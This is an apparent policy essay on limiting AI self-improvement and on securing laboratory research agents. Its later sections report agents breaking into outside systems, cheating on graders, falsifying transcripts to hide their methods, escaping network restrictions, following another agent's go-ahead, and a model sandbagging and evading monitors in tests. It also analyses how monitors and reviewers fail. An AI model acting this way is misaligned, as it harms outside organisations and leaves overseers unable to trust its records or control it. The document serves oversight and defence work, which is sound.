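Research agents need chips to run and to test their ideas. A company can cap the compute they use through the software that assigns jobs to its chips. To impose a cap, a government would need a law and either inspectors or the cooperation of data centre operators.

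Greenblatt's equation, which combines labour and research compute, gives a rough idea of how tight a cap would have to be. With the same labour, halving experimental compute would slow progress by only 27 per cent, and halving the pace of progress would require cutting that compute by 79 per cent. If better AI doubled the effective labour, the laboratory would have to cut its experimental compute by 57 per cent to stay at its old pace. A cap works better if it also covers the chips that the agents run on, because it then reduces labour as well. The exponents are assumptions, but any equation in which labour can partly replace compute gives the same kind of result.

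A compute cap also loosens over time, because each algorithmic improvement lets the laboratory do more with the chips it is allowed. To keep the cap equally tight, a regulator would have to lower it whenever algorithms improved, so it would need to know about improvements that companies treat as trade secrets.

Capping a company's total compute would be easier to check than capping its research compute, but it wouldn't stop the company from moving chips from customers to research, which it might well want to do. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers, and ten of them brought up this choice between serving customers and speeding up research. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries.

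### What power and benchmark records can show

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, make a much more optimistic claim about checking. They argue that records of power, bandwidth and benchmark scores, which operators already keep, can show whether runaway growth is possible and sometimes certify that it isn't. By runaway growth they mean a vertical asymptote in capability, $I$. Their main inequality is

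$$\frac{dI}{dt} \le \Phi(I)\,\varphi(t)$$

Here $\Phi(I)$ describes how strongly present capability raises the speed of improvement, and $\varphi(t)$ is the most that the hardware can contribute. This maximum is the lowest of three limits, set by power, memory bandwidth and input/output bandwidth.

The power ceiling comes from the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which is $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature. A one-gigawatt facility can therefore erase at most about $3.5 \times 10^{29}$ bits a second. Jafari and colleagues multiply this rate by $\sigma$, the largest gain in capability that one processed bit can bring, to get a limit on the speed of improvement. If $\varphi$ stays finite, Ord's integral test applies with $\Phi(I)$ in place of $f(A)$, so there can be no asymptote if $\Phi$ grows no faster than linearly in $I$.

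The mathematics of this step is sound, but $\sigma$ cannot be read from a meter. A better algorithm gets more capability out of each bit, so a fourfold gain in efficiency could raise the ceiling fourfold without increasing electricity use. The paper treats $\sigma$ as a constant. According to the paper, however, growth can run away even when compute, data and energy are frozen, if the feedback through algorithms is strong enough. Power records can therefore rule out runaway growth only if the algorithmic feedback is already known to be weak, and the estimates of $r$, which address that question, are disputed.

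Jafari and colleagues use benchmarks to plot the logarithm of the speed of improvement against the logarithm of capability. A slope above 1 is a sign of possible runaway growth, but the slope depends on where the capability scale has its zero. Suppose a model's score rises from 100 to 110 and the speed of improvement rises from 10 to 11 points a year. The slope is 1.0. Subtracting 50 from every score changes nothing about the models, but it lowers the slope to 0.52. Adding 100 instead raises it to 1.95. They mistakenly claim that their slope does not depend on such choices. They set the zero at a reference date, so the slope depends on which date they choose.

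The test also treats a failure to detect a slope above 1, together with the hardware ceiling, as a certificate of safety. But with few or noisy measurements, the test will usually miss such a slope even if it exists. By the paper's formula, if measured speeds vary by about 30 per cent through noise and the scores in the sample vary by about 10 per cent, detecting a true slope of 1.2 with the usual 80 per cent reliability takes roughly 1,400 measurements, far more than the number of models any laboratory releases.

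Even a correct certificate would do little to reassure a defender, because capability could double every month for years and still pass without ever reaching infinity. The framework has a more modest use in inspections. Records of power and bandwidth put an upper limit on how much computing a facility can have done, so an inspector could use them to catch a company running many more chips than it had declared, but not to find out what the chips were working on. The paper lists power caps, job throttles and evaluation gates as ways to control growth, but it does not describe their design or apply its tests to real data.

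### Smaller steps and waiting periods

A limit on step size would let a laboratory improve its models by only a set amount before stopping to test them. An earlier Anthropic policy was similar, calling for tests that would give warning at least a sixfold increase in effective compute before a model became dangerous. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips, so in principle the policy covered gains that measuring power use would miss.

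In practice, nobody could measure the step well enough. Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that by October 2024 it had found that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that its methods couldn't predict such margins with confidence. Version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the effective-compute checkpoints, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A regulator outside the company would face the same difficulty, since published estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ more than tenfold.

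A waiting period is much easier to check. According to The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*, Anthropic is trying out a rule that nobody may use a new frontier model to help build stronger models in the first 14 days after its training ends. An inspector could verify compliance with only the date training ended and the records of which model did which job.

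The rule directly affects generation time because it allows at most 26 self-improvement cycles a year. At today's pace it would do very little. It would add at most 15 per cent to a three-month cycle, and the effective delay would be smaller because the previous model keeps working in the meantime. The rule would start to matter if the cycle shrank to a few weeks, so it is sensible to have it in place beforehand.

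This limit has two obvious gaps. An agent that improves the code around a model, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, doesn't have to wait for a new model. The limit also exempts safety research, which is hard to separate from building a successor. Claude Sonnet 5 did both when it prepared alignment training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8.

### Work that needs a person's approval

A rule could also reserve certain steps for people, such as starting a large training run or changing the code that trains the next model. In the Beijing statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Field and colleagues quote, scientists proposed that no AI system should "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval".

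If a rule required people to approve steps in an AI system's self-improvement, the company would have to enforce it, because only the company sees what its agents do. An outside overseer would need the agents' logs and the approval records, and would have to know whether the person who approved a step understood it. One interviewee pointed out that the rule is also hard to define, since a compiler that optimises code is in some sense software improving software.

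Requiring human approval slows research only by the time the reviews take. Ten reviewers who each handle 20 proposals in an eight-hour day have 24 minutes for each. If the agents begin to produce 2,000 proposals a day instead of 200, either most proposals wait or the reviewers spend less than two and a half minutes on each. The company will be under pressure to shorten the reviews or let an AI system do them. One interviewee, a professor, expected companies to try to remove people from the loop "by all means" once people became the bottleneck. The approval rule would then remain in place but no longer slow the research. An auditor could detect this by tracking how long each approval takes and how often reviewers reject proposals.

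### What company thresholds trigger

The remaining limit is a decision not to train or use a model. For now AI companies make this decision themselves, under policies that tie safeguards to capability thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI define the threshold for automated AI research very differently:

| Threshold | What counts as reaching it | What the company then has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI research | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Make a strong case that its safeguards are adequate |
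| OpenAI, High | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Meet a higher security standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

In April 2026, Anthropic clarified the wording of its policy in version 3.1. Readers had noticed that "doubling the rate of progress" could mean doubling either the progress of AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the first meaning and described the change as minor, but the two meanings differ substantially. In Greenblatt's equation, doubling researchers' effective labour raises the pace of progress by a factor of only 1.46. Whether progress has doubled also depends on the baseline. METR's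 factor of about 2 compares Anthropic's recent pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's baseline is 2018 to 2024.

The second of OpenAI's Critical tests requires a fivefold speedup, so a company could pass Anthropic's threshold and still fall far short of OpenAI's. The speedup must also last "several months", so the test comes very late. If that means three months, a laboratory moving at five times its 2024 pace would make 15 months' worth of progress before the test confirmed the speedup. The first test, a superhuman research agent, could give an earlier warning, but *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI doesn't define such an agent well enough to distinguish it from the narrow superhuman abilities that models already have.

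That critique also points out that OpenAI never specifies which safeguards would meet the Critical standard, and that the company evaluates itself. The system card for GPT-5.5 reports outside evaluations of biological and cyber risks and of whether the model deliberately underperformed on tests, but none of self-improvement. The proposed remedy is for independent bodies to decide when a company has reached a threshold.

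OpenAI's cyber threshold is vaguely worded, and after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, experts disagreed about whether the break-in met its definition of Critical. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if it did not, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. The same article included the view that a model might have to find an even more serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core.

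An earlier, stricter version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or even store a model only if the model was far enough below the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. As thezvi reads version 3, it requires nothing to happen before a release. Anthropic has to argue that its models are safe, but it decides for itself whether the argument is good enough. It commits to holding back only while it leads the field, on the grounds that the world could end up less safe if careful developers paused while careless ones continued.

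OpenAI had made a similar exception a year earlier. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Such exceptions are reasonable for each company by itself, but they work badly together. If every company slows down only when it is clearly ahead, the rule can restrain at most one company at a time, and none when the leaders are close. According to Anthropic, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

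Version 3 did add some outside scrutiny. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and since April its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, can request an external review and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic also stated that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. These changes make it easier to find out what the company is doing, but whether they make it more likely to stop depends on who reads the reports and what those readers can do about them.

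### Models that stay inside the laboratory

Many rules take effect when a company releases a model. That is too late to limit self-improvement, because a model can help build its successor as soon as the company's staff have access to it. Staff had this access to the three unreleased models in METR's study.

This gap may widen. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that are good at AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason for withholding such a model, which came up in 12 interviews, was that releasing it would speed up competitors. Those who expected releases mostly said that companies need revenue to satisfy investors. A company could also sell a weaker version and keep the strongest for its own research.

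OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers part of the gap, because a model that reaches the Critical level during development needs safeguards whether or not the company plans to release it. For models at the High level, the restriction applies to deployment. Anthropic's policy for internal models mostly requires reporting. The company must update its Risk Report within 30 days of realising that an internal model changes the risks enough to require an update. At the pace METR estimated, a laboratory makes as much progress in those 30 days as it previously made in about two months.

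Few laws cover how AI companies use their own models internally. Most of the European Union AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply when they are placed on the market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and to send the state regular summaries of those assessments. The law gives officials information they would otherwise lack, but not the power to stop a training run or take a model away from a company's researchers.

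The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that the separate "frontier compliance framework" Anthropic wrote alongside its main policy contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. He also criticises a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress, which he says would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it extremely difficult for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including supporting SB 53 and delaying Mythos.

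Amodei has since asked for stronger regulatory powers. In the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposes that companies assess a model's alignment, monitoring and security before they begin training it or using it internally (reported by Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the model, and regulators could block internal training and use as well as commercial release. He also wants limits on recursive self-improvement and on the overall pace of development. Such a law would close most of the gap, but the regulator would need staff who could judge a frontier model in weeks.

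### The pauses of 2026

Both companies chose to slow down in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was developing. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company then paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards. Many other jobs involving Astra had to wait until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

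The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra*. The episode shows that a threshold can have consequences inside a laboratory, at least when a serious incident has just drawn attention to the risk. But this was the cyber threshold, and OpenAI framed the work as a matter of security and containment. OpenAI also said it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes this as a rewrite, so the self-improvement thresholds may change before OpenAI applies them.

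Anthropic's delay was different because no emergency forced it. Amodei announced in his second essay that the company would start pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model in January 2027 instead of November 2026. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that no incident prompted the decision and that the company may wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. In the meantime, it is tightening security around its model weights, and it has already fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

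Research can continue while a training run is postponed. If Anthropic's researchers and their agents keep finding better methods for another six weeks, the model they start training in January will be better than the one they would have started in November. This larger improvement offsets part of the delay and is harder to test. Reassigning staff may slow self-improvement more. Anthropic has transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. Those people are no longer speeding up self-improvement, and some of them are building the defences it requires.

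### Stopping, pacing or carrying on

Critics found Anthropic's position hard to defend even before the delay. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that after Anthropic announced it had met its threshold, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published a statement condemning the company for racing towards recursive self-improvement. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, shares this criticism.

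The case for stopping is strongest when the danger is hard to measure. Nobody can say in advance how large the next step will be, companies have struggled to tell whether they have passed their own thresholds, and a laboratory near the critical level of feedback may see nothing unusual at first. If one can't tell how close the danger is, a wide safety margin makes sense, and stopping gives the widest. Stopping is also easier to verify than slowing down, because inspectors can look for any large training run instead of judging whether a permitted one is too fast. But research could continue in small experiments that inspectors wouldn't notice, and a stop in one country leaves the others free to go on.

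Amodei argues that development should go slowly enough for safety work to keep up, so that people still get the medical and scientific benefits. In September he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could see things that power meters can't measure, including new algorithms, internal models and how staff use them. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic show some of what this can achieve, but also its limits, because Anthropic decided what METR could publish. An evaluator who can't disclose a problem or stop a project has to rely on the company to act.

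A company that slows its development loses some of its lead. Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often a few months apart, and he estimates that American models are six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By those figures, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the American lead if Chinese laboratories kept going. American companies could accept one or two such delays but not many more, which is why he wants rules that bind everyone.

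The same figures are also used to argue against slowing down, because if the most careful company falls behind, a less careful one will set the pace. Anthropic used this reasoning when it weakened its policy, and Calvin quotes a later comment from the company that "you can't do safety from second place". This is a good reason for a company not to stop alone, but a poor reason to oppose a rule for all companies, since none of them would have to fall behind. Such a rule would still leave the problem of foreign competitors, and it would delay useful technology. One researcher at a frontier company told Field and colleagues that automated AI research might arrive and turn out to be "not that big of a deal", in which case a ban would have done harm without any benefit.

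The United States government has so far relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". No court can enforce it, and a company that went faster would lose only its reputation for keeping promises.

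### Red lines or transparency

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers were divided on red lines, defined in the study as limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments.

Even supporters saw difficulties. A forecasting researcher pointed out that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger it is meant to prevent. A benchmark score is easy to check but may mean little, while "autonomous self-improvement" describes the real worry but is almost impossible to measure. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance without very intrusive surveillance. Timing was also a problem, because a limit set too early blocks useful work and one set too late has no effect. Still, a former researcher at a frontier company, who called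 red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", saw some merit in a crude rule.

Many of the sceptics preferred transparency, and suggested that companies should have to report how far they have automated their research and show outsiders which models they use internally. According to the study's abstract, almost all participants favoured such measures, but in the results only five clearly preferred them to fixed thresholds. These findings are compatible, because a participant could favour both.

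The interview results are also uncertain because Field and colleagues did not randomly select the 182 researchers they invited, and they used an AI system to sort some of the answers into categories. They held the interviews in August and September 2025, before most of the acceleration that METR measured, so some participants may have since changed their minds.

The dispute over whether Anthropic had reached a factor of 2 supports the complaint about red lines. But transparency alone would not have slowed anything either. A workable rule could combine red lines with transparency. Companies would report several simple measures, such as research compute, the time between internal models and the share of work done without approval, and the rule would fix in advance what happens when any of them passes a set value. Each measure would be crude, but a company would find it harder to keep all of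 them within their limits while speeding up than to argue about a single estimate of its pace.

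## Securing and overseeing AI research agents inside a laboratory

Most limits on self-improvement depend on records of what a company's agents did and on the agents staying within the systems the company gave them. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic reached real systems outside their tests, and some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own records. A laboratory therefore has to defend the improvement loop, because damage to it can carry over into future models.

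### Agents with an insider's access

In their October 2026 paper for RAND, Sarma and colleagues argue that AI research inside laboratories is "already a security problem" because the access agents need is enough to create one. Even an agent that only writes routine code for a training run needs permission to change that code. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on agents being able to design their own successors, or on how much AI speeds up research, which they consider unclear. They also find no systematic reporting of how much AI research is automated or how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, so outsiders can't tell how many agents have this access.

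Stealing a model's weights gives a thief the current model, and stealing training code and experimental results also provides much of what the laboratory needs to build the next one. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), a stolen model could even keep improving itself. Tampering is harder to notice than theft. A research agent, acting on its own or under an outsider's control, could alter a few training examples or make one test easier to pass, and the laboratory would build the damage into its next model.

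Two small cases at OpenAI show how models can misuse insider access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal model published a researcher's access token, a digital key to an account, in a public code repository while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task. OpenAI also describes a model that couldn't find something it needed, explored its user's other running machines, and then tried unsuccessfully to get into other employees' machines. OpenAI rated this behaviour as low-severity.

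Security staff have long experience with human insiders. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) compares AI systems to people such as Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency who knew the identities of covert American agents. The risk also exists outside laboratories, since the US military now runs AI models on classified networks. Some protections against human insiders also work for AI agents, such as giving each one only the access its job requires. Requiring two people to approve a sensitive action, as banks and armies often do, works less well when applied to AI agents. Two people are unlikely to be corrupt in the same way, but two copies of a model have the same training, so if one would abuse its access in some situation, the other may well do so too.

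### How one flaw reaches the next model

Suppose a laboratory trains a model on programming tasks, and one of the tests gives full marks to programs that look up the expected answer instead of computing it. The model learns to use this shortcut. The laboratory then has the model write and grade training tasks for its successor. Because the model has learned to treat the shortcut as good work, it approves some examples that use it, and the successor learns from them. Fixing the original test then doesn't remove the flaw, which is now in the model and in the data it approved.

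A flaw in code can also affect later models. If an agent makes a mistake in the software that checks training data, the next model trains on whatever the software missed. That model may later maintain the same software, and if it has learned the same bad habits as the agent, it will be less likely to find the mistake.

Suppose that agents produce 1,000 flawed training examples for each new model. The first reviewer catches 90 per cent, so 100 get through. If the model trained on those 100 is a slightly worse reviewer and catches 80 per cent, its successor trains on 200. If that successor catches 70 per cent, the next model trains on 300. The number has tripled in two generations, even though the agents produced the same number of flawed examples each time. A reviewer whose standards didn't depend on the training data, such as a fixed test, would have kept it at 100.

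OpenAI found evidence for the early part of this process when it investigated the July attack on Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a training run with a growing rate of complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files or for the code that graded the work. Training then reinforced this behaviour. The run contributed to the internal model responsible for most of the attack, and OpenAI thinks the reinforcement may have made that model more likely to use similar methods. It found the pattern by reviewing the records with improved monitors. The evidence doesn't cover the last step, in which a flawed model judges its successor, but Anthropic's experiment with Claude Sonnet 5 shows that laboratories have begun to let one model prepare another's training data.

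A broken test can also cause harm directly. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation behind the July attack, and some of those 198 may have had no solution. Agents rarely gave up on them. These 198 tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed while coordinating the attack.

METR has called for investigations that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and test whether the developer's remedies address the cause. The Decoder reports that such investigations could take weeks or months. Anthropic's newest internal models finished training only a month or two apart, and at that pace a laboratory could finish a successor before investigators knew what was wrong with its predecessor. The laboratory could avoid this problem by discarding the suspect model, but that is expensive. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model behind the July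 attack, and after an escape in September it decided to start a fresh training run instead of repairing the old one.

### Security levels for model weights

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* introduced a scale for how well a laboratory can protect its models from theft. Each level describes the strongest attacker that the laboratory could probably stop:

- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professional attackers making opportunistic attempts.
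- Level 3: cybercrime groups and insiders.
- Level 4: the standard operations of leading state hacking organisations.
- Level 5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

Research agents fit this scale awkwardly. They count as insiders, which suggests level 3, but security teams usually picture an insider as an employee with ordinary skills. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, given the right tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. An agent built on such a model could combine an employee's access with skills that laboratories used to expect only from much stronger attackers. The scale also measures protection against theft, so a laboratory could rank high on it by making its weights very hard to copy and still let an agent change the training data for the next model.

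OpenAI's protections for Astra address some of this. They include stricter isolation, encryption of the model versions saved during training, monitoring of all its internal work, and an alignment evaluation required before staff can use a model. The evaluation is particularly useful for the loop because it comes before the model can contribute to its successor. None of these measures translates directly into a RAND level.

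*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* argues that the point when agents become strong autonomous researchers is a "natural deadline" for having key security measures ready. OpenAI missed a deadline of roughly this kind, moving Astra to more secure systems only after agents running on an earlier model had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

### What agents reached in 2026

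The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of a cybersecurity evaluation in which OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, reports that roughly 1,200 agents nevertheless exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored their work. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data, as well as credentials for the company's messaging platform.

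Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to the agents' activity, and the next day they linked it to the intrusion. OpenAI confirmed its models' role on 21 July, The Record reports in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By then the agents had also reached OpenAI's own research cluster.

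OpenAI could have noticed much sooner. An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission in late May, about seven weeks before the alert. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people who handled it didn't know how significant those exchanges were, and the evaluations resumed once the affected service was running again. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it wasn't using them on these evaluations. It has since required them for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and has set clearer rules about who can stop a run.

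For anyone who audits agents, METR's most worrying finding is that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained passages that the agents had falsified, though always on a small scale. The agents did this to hide how they had obtained their answers, on the mistaken assumption that the scorer would read the transcripts. An audit based on such records could approve work that never happened as described, so the laboratory needs to keep a second record that agents can't alter.

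After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own evaluations. In 141,006 runs, it found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in the most serious case the model reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude's malicious software ran on 15 real systems. The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic found all three on 23 and 24 July. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account three days later. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

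Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. That assessment seems fair for much of what happened, but less so for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was real and kept attacking. The newest of the three models stopped when it realised the same thing, though Anthropic warns against reading much into this difference because the models faced different situations. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs of the incidents, and has promised more continuous monitoring and closer checks on the outside firms that build its test environments.

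OpenAI's September case began in a training run that should have had no live internet access. On 20 September an agent got round the restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, TechSpot reports.

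OpenAI had written a safety case, an argument for why the run was safe. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* quotes the company's admission that this argument assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Neither assumption held. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI later found other cases of agents reaching outside services, and its monitor had underrated the seriousness of some of them. In some alerts, the system had treated an agent's failure to get the information it was seeking as a sign that the agent hadn't got out. OpenAI has since added two independent blocks, each of which should be enough to prevent the same kind of escape, and revised its procedures for stopping a run.

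| What agents reached | First access | Developer found it | Others learned of it from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | 19–20 July | 21 July |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | April, in the earliest case | 23–24 July | 27 July |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September |
| Public chatbot (OpenAI) | 20 September | 15 minutes later | Within a week |

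Disclosure can be slow even after the developer knows about an incident. In the Australian case, OpenAI took 54 days to find the access and another 30 to tell the government. Australian authorities said no individual's personal data was involved. In another case, OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had taken over a German wiki site until Reuters reported it. Nolan (2026) writes that unnamed employees had known about the swarm for weeks.

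OpenAI has notified dozens of outside organisations that its agents got round their security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems. Its review will take months, so more cases may come to light. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes summer incidents in which agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites, apparently without exposing any non-public information. A lack of reported incidents outside the laboratory is therefore weak evidence that agents are behaving well.

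### What monitors can see

A monitor is usually another AI system that reads what an agent does and, where possible, the reasoning it writes down before acting. If it finds something suspicious, it alerts a person or stops the work. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but the test was easier than a new incident would be because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the attack. OpenAI also replayed earlier misbehaviour by its long-running internal model. New safeguards caught considerably more than before and missed only low-severity actions, but these too were situations OpenAI already knew about.

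Written reasoning is useful only if it reflects what the model is doing. Research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that it sometimes doesn't (Fortune, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions.

OpenAI nevertheless says that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to avoid detection, Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes evaded internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, which suggests that evasion may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

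These results come mostly from tests in which people asked the model to evade monitoring, so they measure its ability to do so rather than its tendency. OpenAI also has reassuring evidence about that tendency from a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. But a model that reveals less in its reasoning could also receive fewer flags without behaving any better. To tell whether behaviour has improved, a laboratory needs to check the agent's changes without relying on its reasoning, for example by comparing its code and data with what the task required.

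Labs also need to agree on what happens after a monitor raises an alert. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* notes that there is still no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause. OpenAI's own rule for the most severe alerts is that staff must pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In the September case, detection was faster and a person responded well within that limit, but the run then continued for about two hours past the limit.

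### Three thousand flags a day

Monitors may flag more agent actions than a laboratory's staff have time to review. Suppose a laboratory has 30,000 research agents, and each performs 100 consequential actions a day, such as changing shared code or starting an experiment. If monitors flag 0.1 per cent of these three million actions, people have 3,000 flags to review each day. At ten minutes each, this takes 500 hours, the full working time of about 63 people on eight-hour shifts.

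Nearly all of those flags would probably be false alarms. Suppose that ten of the three million actions are truly harmful and that the monitor flags nine of them. Only one flag in 333 would be real. A reviewer who handles 48 flags in a shift would see a real one about every seven working days, and would have learned by then that dismissing a flag is almost always right. Anthropic's search also suggests that serious events can be rare. It found them in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, though a run and an action aren't the same unit.

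The laboratory could make its monitor less sensitive. With a tenth as many flags, review would take only 50 hours a day, but the monitor would miss more harmful actions. The laboratory could instead limit which agents may take consequential actions. This would reduce the number of flags without making the monitor less sensitive, but it would slow research.

Flags also arrive in bunches. The 500 hours of review, spread evenly over day and night, would keep about 21 reviewers at work at any time. If 700 agents joined an attack and each triggered one flag in the same hour, those flags alone would take 117 hours to review. The 21 reviewers would need about five and a half hours, far longer than OpenAI's 30 minutes. Grouping related flags would help a lot, but someone has to recognise that they are related. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several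 signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, partly because the people who handled the July outage didn't know what colleagues had seen in May.

Self-improvement makes the shortage of reviewers worse. If efficiency gains let a laboratory run twice as many agents, and each is flagged as often as before, the laboratory needs twice as many reviewers. Hiring and training them takes months. Better-behaved agents would offset some of the increase, but the laboratory would need to keep reviewing the agents to know that they had improved.

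### AI systems as reviewers

Laboratories can respond by having AI systems do more of the reviewing, since these systems can read every transcript and don't become less careful after 300 false alarms. When OpenAI ran its automatic review system on records from the July attack, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. People already can't investigate an incident of this size without such help. METR's three investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyze and delegated much of the work to AI agents, which they described as "often-unreliable".

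The main objection is that AI reviewers may share the flaws of the systems they review. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 harmful actions and a reviewer catches 900. A second reviewer that also catches 90 per cent, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, would miss only 10 of the remaining 100. But if it shares many of the first reviewer's blind spots, it might catch only 30 and miss 70. A laboratory that assumed the reviewers' mistakes were unrelated would then underestimate the number of undetected harmful actions by a factor of seven.

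Reviewers can also be influenced by other agents, because they have to read what those agents write. In the July attack, one agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and paused. It went ahead after another agent wrote "GO" and set a deadline. OpenAI concluded that its agents didn't consistently distrust goals from other agents, and is now training its models to reject unauthorised instructions.

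The same attack is also evidence against the strongest version of the objection. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data. OpenAI also found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. A copy of the model that is not working on the task and is instructed only to look for violations may therefore catch violations that the working copy would commit. This helps with faults that depend on the situation, such as persisting at an impossible task, but much less with flaws that training has built into both copies, which are the kind that the improvement loop passes on.

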